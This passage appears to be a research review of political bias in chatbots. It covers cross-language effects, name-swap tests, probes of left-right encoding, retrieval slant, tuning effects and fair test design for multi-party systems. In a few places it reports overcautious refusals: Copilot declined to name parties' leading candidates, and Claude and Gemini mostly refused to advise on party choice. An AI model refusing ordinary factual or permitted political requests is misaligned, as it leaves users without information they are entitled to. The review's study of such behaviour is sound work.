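All four models wrote more favourably about Chinese issues in Chinese. On Xi's approach to governance, GPT-4o Mini was mostly neutral in English and most often supportive in Chinese. OpenAI is unlikely to have trained a model to praise Xi in Chinese, so differences in what people write in the two languages are a more plausible cause. Weeber and colleagues found that political tuning in English carried over to four other Western European languages, which also suggests that the difference comes from the training data, although tuning may carry over less well to Chinese.

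Language alone can't explain the results on the American issues, because switching to Chinese made the American models more favourable and the Chinese models more critical. If all four models had learned from the same Chinese web pages and nothing else mattered, they should have moved in the same direction. The totals for these issues are hard to interpret as support for a country, though, since one of the "American" issues is closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States.

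Lim and Röttger measured the effects of language and the developer's country with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of responses contain the same mix of stances and rises as the mixes become less alike. It averaged 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between American and Chinese models, so language mattered slightly more overall. Language had the larger effect on many Chinese issues, including Xi's governance, the pandemic and technological self-reliance. The developer's country had the larger effect on several American issues, including influence in Latin America, economic policy and natural disasters.

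Maarten Buyl and colleagues made a broader comparison of developers in a study published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model then rated how positively its own description portrayed the person. Western models were generally more positive about figures associated with human rights and inclusivity, while Chinese models were generally more positive about figures associated with state stability and economic control.

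Each company chooses both its pretraining text and its tuning, so neither study can show whether the text or the tuning produced the differences between developers. DeepSeek probably used more Chinese text in pretraining than Meta did, and it also had to tune its models to comply with Chinese rules on political content. Lim and Röttger acknowledge this problem and present their findings about developers as descriptive. A better test would compare two companies' tuned versions of the same open base model, because only the tuning would differ.

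Comparing companies within one country partly solves the problem, since they probably collect similar web text. Dolan reports that Buyl and colleagues found that Gemini strongly favoured progressive values while Grok tended towards conservative nationalism. Tuning is a likely cause, but xAI can also train Grok on posts from its own social network, X. The result conflicts with the Wahl-O-Mat test, in which Grok 3 Mini agreed most with the German Greens. A model may describe nationalist politicians favourably and still agree with the Greens on policy questions, so a developer's influence could depend on the task.

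The developer's country seems to matter less for party knowledge, as European models had no advantage on German politics in the MÖVE benchmark.

### Politicians' names

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) took 450 sentences from European news articles and changed only the name in each, inserting 1,319 politicians one at a time. They asked seven models whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the person. Doing this in six languages gave them nearly 25 million answers.

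A sentence about someone who helped to solve a conflict should get the same label whoever that person is. To measure how far models fell short of this, Elbouanani and colleagues calculated:

inconsistency = average over sentences of [−sum over labels of (p × log p)]

Here p is the share of names for which the model gave the sentence a particular label. If the label is the same for every name, the sentence scores 0. If the label is "positive" for half the names and "neutral" for the other half, the sentence scores 1 (using base-2 logarithms).

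All seven models were inconsistent in all six languages. They gave more positive labels to politicians on the left, centre-left and centre, and more negative ones to those on the right and far right. The effect was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and stronger in the larger versions of Llama and Qwen than in the smaller ones.

Elbouanani and colleagues then replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. Inconsistency fell, and most of the political pattern disappeared. Models still rated sentences with women's names slightly higher and those with Russian and other non-Western names lower.

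The sentences were the same in both tests, so most of the political slant must come from what models associate with particular names. Those associations go well beyond recognising a name, since the models' answers about Pedro Sánchez and Olaf Scholz, both social democrats, followed nearly the same pattern (a similarity of 0.92), as did those about the left-wing politicians Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Jeremy Corbyn (0.89).

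Models probably learned most of these associations in pretraining, since tuning adds few facts about Spanish or French politicians. But tuning may have changed how strongly they affect an answer. A base model might link Mélenchon to the radical left without labelling sentences about him any differently. This study did not compare models before and after tuning.

Researchers can also hide parties' names, as Peters and colleagues did when they found that the AfD gained most from a neutral label. A label such as "Party A" is safer than an invented party name, because a name like "Freedom and Homeland Party" would indicate roughly where the party stands. This is less of a problem with politicians, since an invented surname reveals little about their politics.

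### Left and right inside the model

Researchers can also look for political information in the numbers a model computes before it answers. In the Brown University thesis *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) tested whether three small tuned models encode the left-right positions of members of the European Parliament, and whether the models use the same components for them as for American politicians.

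The components were attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of them. Nourji asked each model for a statement by a named politician and recorded the output of every head just before the model began to write. For each head, he then fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe:

predicted position = sum over the head's output numbers of [weight × number]

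The actual positions came from voting records, so legislators who usually vote the same way have similar positions. Nourji chose the weights using half of the politicians and tested them on the other half. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings for the best head in each model.

| Politicians | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
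| US Congress, 1999–2005 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80–0.81 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

The models encode the European left-right axis, but much less well than the American one. The age of the European data can't be the main reason, because probes scored almost as high on members of Congress from the same years as on recent members. A probe that could tell only whether a politician belonged to the left or right half of a chamber, and guessed the order within each half, would score about 0.75. The American probes scored higher than that and the European ones scored lower.

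Nourji suggests that members of the European Parliament appear less often in English text, and that many of the pages about them are in other languages. This fits the training-data explanation for uneven knowledge, but all three models had already been tuned. Running the same probes on their base versions would show whether the gap existed before tuning.

The heads that best predicted American positions were largely the same ones that worked best for Europeans. When Nourji ranked all the heads by their scores on each group, the two rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92. Part of this overlap comes from recognising names. When he asked the models only to spell American politicians' names backwards, the best heads still predicted their politics with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77. But the ranking of heads in that task correlated less with the other two, at 0.48 to 0.62, so the political prompts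 must have added something.

Models may have learned left and right mainly from American politics and may reuse the same components for Europe. That could cause errors about a party like the ChristenUnie, whose positions don't fit one American axis. Nourji's results can't confirm this, because a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it to write an answer. He also did not test the second axis in the European voting data, which is support for or opposition to European integration. This explanation would be more convincing if models encoded that axis poorly even for well-known politicians.

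### What a web search can change

Web search adds facts to a chatbot's prompt, which should help most with the parties the model has the least information about. A test by Peters and colleagues supports this. When the prompt included a clear passage about the party's position, German parties' scores for accuracy, impartiality and appropriate confidence ranged only from 94% to 99%. Without a passage, Qwen's score for the Left was 28 points lower than for the other parties.

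Live search is less reliable because nobody has picked the right passage in advance. If a small party's website has no page on housing, the top results may be a rival's press release and a newspaper column criticising the party. The order of the results can also matter. When passages about a German party contradicted each other, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often followed whichever came first, though Peters and colleagues did not find this in their Dutch test.

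Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, examined how models select facts from articles with different political leanings. They gave models 1,907 questions about American news, each with one article from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. They broke the articles' answers to each question into separate facts and identified about 5,200 that might sway readers because only one side had chosen to include them. Such facts can be perfectly true. For each side, they calculated:

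selective bias = slanted facts from that side in the model's answer / all slanted facts from that side

Llama 2 reproduced 55% of the slanted facts from the left, 57% from the centre and 60% from the right. Across the four models compared, the gap between right and centre ranged from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points and was not statistically significant for any single model. Several newer models reproduced slanted facts from the centre most often. The models therefore reproduced many slanted facts, but did not consistently reproduce more from one side.

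If this also holds for European parties, the choice of pages may matter more than the model's own leanings. Suppose a model repeats 60% of the slanted facts in any article. If a search finds three articles hostile to the PVV and one friendly to it, each with ten slanted facts, the answer will contain 18 hostile facts and 6 friendly ones, even though the model itself has no slant.

Telling a model to be neutral may not solve this. Lai and colleagues found that such instructions, and extra tuning against slanted answers, reduced slant mainly by making models leave out more facts of every kind. The strongest method cut slanted facts from 10.0% to 2.4% of Qwen2's answers, but it also cut the share of other available facts that Qwen2 included from 54% to 21%.

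There is much less evidence from outside the United States. In the 2024 European test by Damião and colleagues, all four search engines and ChatGPT mentioned the radical right most often, but Copilot, which had live web access, did not. In their American test, however, the issues Copilot mentioned closely resembled those in the results of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Copilot and ChatGPT are different products with different rules about elections, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of search.

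An informal test from the same period shows how the language of a question can change the sources a chatbot uses. For *Don't Bother Asking AI About the EU Elections*, written for the German newsroom CORRECTIV, Marinov put 12 questions to Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT in German, English and Russian. When asked whether China was democratic, Gemini answered no in German. In English it answered that this depended on the definition of democracy, and in Russian that there was no clear answer. When asked in English whether Ukraine's president was a dictator, Copilot used an article about the American commentator Tucker Carlson, who had called him one.

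Copilot also did badly on German parties' leading candidates. In German it got only the FDP's right, in English it declined to answer, and in Russian it named the wrong person for all five parties it covered. These examples are now mainly of historical interest, because the chatbots were much weaker than today's and Marinov did not measure how much answers varied when he repeated a question. But they show that even a chatbot with web access can answer accurately about a party in one language and inaccurately in another.

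For a better test, researchers could ask one chatbot the same questions about every party on the same day, with search off and then on, and record which pages it retrieved. They could also repeat the questions with each party's official position in the prompt. If the chatbot's answers about BBB became more accurate with the official positions but not with live search, the search results would be the problem. If the chatbot had the official positions and still advised voters whose views matched BBB to choose the PVV, the cause would be a bias toward the PVV or a problem with comparing parties, and adding more facts would not fix it.

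### Before and after tuning

Comparing a base model with its tuned version keeps the developer and the pretraining data the same. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this with seven open models from American, French and Chinese companies in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries, such as one in which a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace. The models had to pick which country had acted more justifiably, and separately which had acted less justifiably.

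Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and the order of the options, and based their main results on the 31 scenarios in which models usually gave consistent answers to the two questions. They scored the models' attitude to China as:

favourability = log P(China) − log P(other country)

A score of 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. The table shows the results in English for the Chinese companies' models.

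| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Tuning moved three of these four models towards China. It moved all three Western models, from Mistral, Meta and Google, away from China by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven models therefore moved in the direction one might expect from the developer's country, but a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight. The Western models did not necessarily move towards their developers' own countries. In English, the tuned version of France's Mistral was unfavourable to France (−1.46), and it favoured France only when prompted in French (+0.45).

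This is good evidence that tuning can change which side a model takes, especially for Qwen. It is weaker evidence for the claim in the study's title that the data is not the cause. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the base models may have had preferences that the test did not detect. Base models often fail to answer survey questions in the required format, but this was less of a problem here because six of the seven almost always gave one of the two permitted answers. Even so, a model that answers in the right format can split its probability evenly between the answers because it has not followed the question.

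Qwen's preference also depended on how it answered. When Bladon and Bent let the models explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, Qwen picked China almost exactly half the time. The probabilities behind its choices still favoured China, but only by 0.84. A user who reads a chatbot's explanation may therefore see much less bias than the forced choice suggests.

The pattern was similar for invented countries. The tuned Qwen most favoured Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, and least favoured Bretherland, which sounds English. Mistral's preferences were roughly the reverse. The models must have learned in pretraining which names sound Chinese or English, even if tuning determined which ones they favoured. In that case, the two explanations would be partly complementary.

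A model's preference between countries may also have different causes from its preference between the SPD and the CDU/CSU. Developers have obvious commercial and legal reasons to care how a model discusses China, but few to care which German party it agrees with. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's policy opinions already resembled those in its pretraining text before tuning.

### Following one model through its training

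The most informative experiment would follow one open model through every stage of its training. Bladon and Bent propose something similar with OLMo, whose developers publish the model at successive stages. Researchers could test the model several times during pretraining, again after training on example answers, and again after training on preference ratings. At each stage, they would score party knowledge and slant separately for every party in several countries, such as Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Portugal.

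Suppose that at the end of pretraining the model reports 80% of the VVD's positions correctly but only 55% of BBB's, and its own answers agree with each party about half the time. After tuning, its accuracy on each party is unchanged, but it agrees with the VVD on 35% of statements and with GroenLinks-PvdA on 70%. The knowledge asymmetry would then come from pretraining and most of the slant from tuning. If the model already leaned towards GroenLinks-PvdA at the end of pretraining, tuning could at most have strengthened that lean.

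OLMo's pretraining text is public, so researchers could also count how much of it is written by each party and how much is about each party, then check whether accuracy on BBB rises as the model trains on more of either kind. Most of that text is in English, so an open model trained on more Dutch, German and Portuguese text would be a better choice.

The hardest part would be measuring slant in the base model, which may not answer when given a policy statement. Researchers could train a copy of the base model only to answer in the required format, using examples with no political content. Any slant in this copy would be more likely to come from pretraining. But examples of workplace advice were enough to move GPT-4.1 to the left in experiments by Graham and colleagues, so researchers would need to train several copies on different kinds of examples. A slant that appeared in all of them would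 be hard to attribute to the examples.

Following the stages would show when a difference appears, but not which documents or ratings caused it. To find the cause, researchers could make four copies of the model late in pretraining, then train two on extra text about BBB's positions and two on the same amount of unrelated text. Within each pair, one copy would receive the normal tuning and the other a version without political examples. If the extra text made the model more accurate about BBB but it still recommended the PVV to BBB's voters, a lack of text about BBB would not be enough to explain the bad advice. If the bad advice stopped only in the copies tuned without political examples, those examples would be the likely cause.

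## How to measure political bias fairly across party systems

The companies that build chatbots test them for political bias, but their published tests mostly cover American politics. Anthropic's test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair asks for the same kind of help from two opposing sides. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A Claude model grades the two answers for what Anthropic calls even-handedness, meaning whether they are equally thorough and well supported. It also grades whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refused. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score for even-handedness.

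In the results from November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic acknowledged that the test focused on current American debates and did not assess how models handle politics in other countries.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. The policy topics come from American party platforms. A GPT-5 model grades the answers for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without a good reason.

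OpenAI first tested for bias in American English. It reports that the main kinds of bias were the same in other regions in early results, but gives no figures for those regions. The claim also covers only the kinds of bias, not which parties they affect. A model might cover one side more fully in both Texas and the Netherlands, but a Dutch voter would still need to know which of fifteen parties it covers less fully.

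The companies' 2026 updates did not widen these tests. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. It also mentions checks on whether Claude searches the web when people ask about elections around the world, but gives rates only for the American midterms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, on the same 1,350 pairs. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes live vote counts for Brazil and the United States, but refers readers to the 2025 test for political bias.

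Small differences between such scores mean little, because the scores depend on the grader. Amayuelas and colleagues applied a grading procedure like Anthropic's to 12,318 pairs of texts in 16 languages. Three graders from different developers judged the same texts, and the share each called even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. That range is wider than the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini in Anthropic's results.

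The graders did agree that even-handedness was lowest on gender, immigration and climate change, and the imbalance ran in the same direction for all 11 models. Similarly, Anthropic found that models' scores from a Claude grader and a GPT-5 grader correlated at 0.86, so the ranking of models is more reliable than the exact percentages. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed partly because GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

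### Too many pairs

A test with two sides is hard to extend to a country with many parties. Each of n parties can face n − 1 others, and halving the total avoids counting any pair twice:

number of pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

The table shows what would happen if every pair of parties got as many prompts as Anthropic gives its two sides. The last column shows how many pairs would differ significantly by chance if the model were perfectly fair and researchers used the usual 5% threshold. The numbers of parties for Norway, Spain and the Netherlands come from Chen and colleagues' data.

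| Country | Parties | Pairs of parties | Prompt pairs | False alarms expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1,350 | 0.05 |
| Norway | 9 | 36 | 48,600 | 1.8 |
| Spain | 10 | 45 | 60,750 | 2.3 |
| Netherlands | 15 | 105 | 141,750 | 5.3 |

Many pairs of parties are not opponents, which is a more serious obstacle than the amount of text needed. JA21 and the VVD, for example, agreed on most issues in 2025, so asking a model to defend each party's policies would often mean making the same request twice. Producing enough text is more manageable. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that a research team had six models write just over 148,000 texts before the Swedish election that autumn.

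Researchers can divide parties into two camps instead of pairing them. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compares models' attitudes to the governing side and the opposition in each country, so it doesn't impose one left-right scale on them all. But in the Netherlands, this would put the radical-right PVV and the left-wing PRO in the same camp, because both are in opposition.

It would be better to form the camps separately for each proposal. On a yes-or-no question, every party that takes a position is either for or against, so a model needs to write only one text for each side. A grader marks both texts, and each party's score is:

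party score = average over proposals of [mark for the party's side − mark for the other side]

For example, suppose a model writes a case for and a case against each of two proposals, and a grader marks each text out of 10. On the first proposal, the case for gets 8 and the case against gets 6. On the second, the case for gets 5 and the case against gets 8. A party that supports the first proposal and opposes the second scores (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5, and a party with the opposite views scores −2.5. A party that supports both scores (2 − 3) / 2 = −0.5. These four texts would be enough to score fifteen parties, although a real test would need many more proposals.

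One weakness of this method is that two parties can oppose the same tax rise for opposite reasons, one because it thinks the rise is too high and the other because it thinks the rise is too low. A text that makes only one of these arguments helps only the party that holds it.

The Swedish study also worked issue by issue. Models wrote analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts on 107 political issues, and the researchers compared each text's stance with the parties' campaign positions. They found no clear preference for any party in parliament, and most models ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok differed significantly on migration, crime and gender. GPT's average was near the middle mostly because it wrote neutral texts, but the same average can also come from siding with the left on half the issues and the right on the other half.

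### Four standards of fairness

Researchers also have to decide what a fair result would look like. They can hold a chatbot to at least four standards:

- Equal treatment: the chatbot handles every party in the same way.
- Equal accuracy: it reports every party's positions equally well.
- Proportional shares: it mentions or recommends parties in proportion to their votes.
- Agreement with a matching model: it gives each voter the party that a published formula picks.

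These standards can produce different results for the same chatbot. For example, a chatbot in a country with four parties might read three web pages about each party. Researchers might ask it for 20 of each party's positions, then ask it to advise 100 invented voters. According to the formula, each party is the best match for 25 of these voters.

| | Social Democrats | Conservatives | Greens | Farmers' Party |
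|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the vote | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Web pages read | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Positions correct, out of 20 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 10 |
| Voters who fit the party best | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Voters advised to choose it | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The chatbot meets the equal treatment criterion because it follows the same procedure for every party. It fails equal accuracy because its accuracy is 90% for the two largest parties but 50% for the Farmers' Party. It meets the proportional shares criterion because its recommendations exactly match the parties' shares of the vote. It fails agreement with the matching model because at least 15 of the Farmers' Party's voters and 5 of the Greens' must have received the wrong advice.

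Fixing one failure creates another. If the chatbot read ten pages about the Farmers' Party, it might get 18 of that party's positions right too, but it would no longer treat the parties the same way. If it matched all 100 voters correctly, it would recommend the Farmers' Party to 25 of them, two and a half times the party's share of the vote.

The last two standards can conflict even when a study doesn't use equal numbers of invented voters. In the German study of Gemini, the matching model recommended the AfD to about 19% of real voters, but just under 15% had voted for it, so no chatbot could have matched both figures.

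### Whether neutrality is possible

Philosophers have long argued that nobody can be neutral in every sense. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) summarises John Rawls's distinction between neutral procedures, aims and effects. Rawls held that neutral effects were impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably influence people's views.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) apply similar arguments to chatbots in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that no point between left and right is neutral, because moderates hold a political position too. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, since it favours whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also hard to check, because nobody can see a developer's true intentions or predict all the effects of an answer.

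The first of these arguments is especially clear in countries with many parties. A chatbot that moves to the middle in American politics ends up between two parties, but one that does so in Switzerland may agree with the Centre party, as five of the eight models did in the referendum test.

Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. These include refusing to answer, presenting all reasonable viewpoints, labelling biased answers and giving every user the same response. They also consider having many chatbots that differ in their leanings, as newspapers do.

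In a test of which approaches several models already used on American questions, GPT-4o presented a range of views in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, while DeepSeek R1 took a side in 20.8%. In a country with fifteen parties, however, an answer can present both a left-wing and a right-wing view and still leave out most of the parties.

### Choosing a standard for the task

Equal treatment is the easiest standard to test, because researchers can change the party's name in a prompt and compare the answers without knowing the party's positions. But a chatbot that refuses to discuss any party would pass this test. Claude and Gemini came close to this when Spanish researchers asked them which party to choose. If Fisher and colleagues are right about the effects of silence, such refusals may help large parties, which voters already know. Equal treatment is also impractical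 for a general overview of the 27 parties and lists that stood in the 2025 Dutch election, since few people would read 27 summaries of equal length.

If the standard is equal accuracy, researchers do not have to decide how much attention each party deserves. They check the model's answers against a record. Supporters of a small party have as good a claim to correct information as anyone else. But a model could pass by being equally bad on every party. In the four-party example, a developer could do this by lowering accuracy on the other three parties to 50%. Researchers should therefore report the lowest score along with the gap. They also need a separate test of tone, because a chatbot can describe every party correctly and still sound hostile to one.

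Proportional shares make more sense for an overview. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* defines a neutral article as one that presents significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally" without exaggerating fringe ones. It is less clear which proportions to use. A chatbot that followed the 2023 Dutch results would have given NSC more than twice as much space as D66 until the 2025 election, in which NSC lost all its seats. Opinion polls are more current but may not include a new party. A party's popularity should not affect advice to an individual voter.

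A matching model suits voting advice because it gives every voter a right answer that anyone can check, but choosing its formula involves some political choices. For example, a voter might differ from the Greens by 3 points on one issue and agree with them on two others, while differing from the Farmers' Party by 1, 1 and 2 points. Adding up the differences gives 3 for the Greens and 4 for the Farmers' Party, so the Greens are the better match. If the formula squares the differences first, the totals are 9 and 6, and the Farmers' Party is the better match. Researchers could run several reasonable formulas and count a recommendation as wrong only if none of them produces it.

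No standard suits every task, so it is most sensible to choose one for each kind of question. *NewsBench* (2026) similarly uses separate neutrality rules for factual, loaded, open-ended and other kinds of prompts about American news. For European parties, equal accuracy is a good standard for factual questions, equal treatment for requests such as writing a speech, proportional shares for short overviews, and a matching model for voting advice. People can reasonably disagree about these choices, so researchers should state their standard before they run the test.

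### What to check the answers against

Equal accuracy and matching both need a record of where the parties stand, and the choice of record can change the result. Attia and Chudziak mention earlier research in which models' placements of parties closely followed expert surveys but agreed least with the Manifesto Project's coding. The same model could therefore appear accurate or inaccurate depending on the record.

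One advantage of expert surveys is that parties do not grade themselves. The 2024 Chapel Hill survey averaged about 20 specialists per country, so no single opinion decides a party's score. But the survey reduces a party to a few numbers. A party that wants high taxes and little regulation can get the same economic score as one that is moderate on both. The survey also covers only Europe and takes time to include new parties. Chen and colleagues had no expert scores for JA21, so they estimated its position from its votes.

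The Manifesto Project covers more of the world, but still unevenly. Attia and Chudziak chose Japan and South Korea because no other non-Western Asian democracies had enough coded elections for their test. The larger problem is that the data measure how much a party emphasises each topic. If two parties each devote 8% of their programmes to technology and infrastructure, they get the same score even if one wants motorways and the other wants railways. A score of zero for environmental protection does not show whether a party opposes it or just has other priorities. The data are therefore a good record of a party's priorities but a poor guide to what it would do. Human coders also make mistakes, and one category has a misleading name.

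Voting advice applications record each party's position on specific questions, and they often include parties without seats. The parties supply their own answers, so a party can give a popular answer on a subject where its record is less popular. Chen and colleagues also point out that these tools contain only about 20 to 65 statements and that someone has to select them. The Wahl-O-Mat focuses on statements that divide the parties, which helps voters choose but makes the parties look further apart than they are on everyday business.

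There are many more parliamentary votes, and they show what parties did, but a governing party often votes with its coalition partners. From January 2022 to July 2024, D66, the CDA and the ChristenUnie governed with the VVD. Some of their votes in Chen and colleagues' data probably reflect the coalition agreement more than their own programmes. This may be one reason models agreed most with the Socialist Party and other left-wing opposition parties. Votes also provide no data on parties outside parliament, which in the Netherlands means 12 of the 27 parties and lists that stood in 2025.

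Researchers can reduce these problems by testing party knowledge mainly against parties' answers to a voting advice application, and using votes on similar motions as a check. The answers make a good main record because they have the same form as the test questions. If a party told StemWijzer that it supported a measure and later voted against it, a model could reasonably give either answer, so researchers should leave that question out or accept both.

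### A protocol for many parties

Researchers should test a model's knowledge of parties before testing it for bias, since a model with poor information about a party's positions can give bad advice without favouring anyone. They should ask it for every party's position on every statement and count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Including an invented party would also help. If the model confidently describes that party's pension policy, its answers about small real parties deserve less trust.

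Each party needs its own constant-answer baseline, because some parties are easier to guess than others. A simple way to correct for this is:

skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (100% − baseline)

Suppose party A answered "agree" to 70% of the statements, and the model gets 75% of the party's positions right. The model's skill is 5/30, or 0.17. If party B's most common answer covers only 45% of the statements and the model gets 67% right, its skill is 22/55, or 0.40. The model is more accurate on party A but shows more knowledge of party B.

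The number of statements matters too. For an accuracy of p on N statements, the margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / N)

At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points in either direction with 38 statements and about 4.5 points with 400. Rewording the same 38 statements ten times does not solve this problem, because the model may happen to be unusually accurate or inaccurate on those positions. A fair comparison of small parties therefore needs statements from several elections, or votes as well as questionnaires.

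To check for slant, researchers should repeat the test with the parties' correct positions in the prompt and see whether any unequal treatment remains. They also need to know how much a model's answers vary where no bias is expected. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which swaps the names of countries in legal scenarios, counts only differences larger than those between fictional or uncontested pairs, and treats refusals separately. A similar test for parties could give two invented parties identical programmes. If the model's scores for them differ by 3 points, a 3-point difference between the SPD and the CDU/CSU is not evidence of slant.

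Tests of political bias need to vary both the wording and the language of their prompts. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, models wrote a case for a policy, a case against it and several neutral texts, and the researchers measured where the neutral texts fell between the two sides. About 88% of the variation in where they fell came from differences between texts with the same model, language and topic. This variation did not shrink when the researchers turned off the models' randomness, so differences in the prompts were the main cause.

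The effect of language also depended on the topic. A model's neutral texts could be closer to one side in Greek than in English on democracy, but closer to that side in English on another topic, so researchers can't correct for language by adding a fixed number of points. They should report each topic separately and use at least two independent translations. Amayuelas and colleagues had only one, so they could not fully separate the effect of a language from that of their translated phrases.

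Local experts should choose the issues and check the grading. The Swedish team asked whether the state should take over schools, a question an American test would be unlikely to include. Experts can also identify when a text uses one party's preferred term for a policy. Evaluators should use several graders with different political views and publish how often they disagree. Anthropic found that human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a test similar to its own.

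The results should list every party, including those without seats, with the number of statements and the margin of error for each, because an average over all parties can hide a failure on the smallest ones. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would describe a chatbot's biases, with separate versions for different countries and languages. A Dutch label would need fifteen or more rows, but voters could look up just the parties they were considering.

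Researchers also have to record the chatbot's settings. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a test in which 160 American users asked the same questions in their own accounts with ChatGPT's memory on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect that researchers would miss if they tested only a new account. The record should also include whether web search was on, the interface language and any standing instructions from the developer.

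Finally, researchers should report the model's exact version, the date of the test and the date its training text ends with every result. A result can go out of date within a year, as happened when ChatGPT became much less likely to recommend a party in Spain. The training end date also shows what a model could have learned about a party. For example, Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1's knowledge ends in June 2026, just before GroenLinks and the PvdA became PRO.
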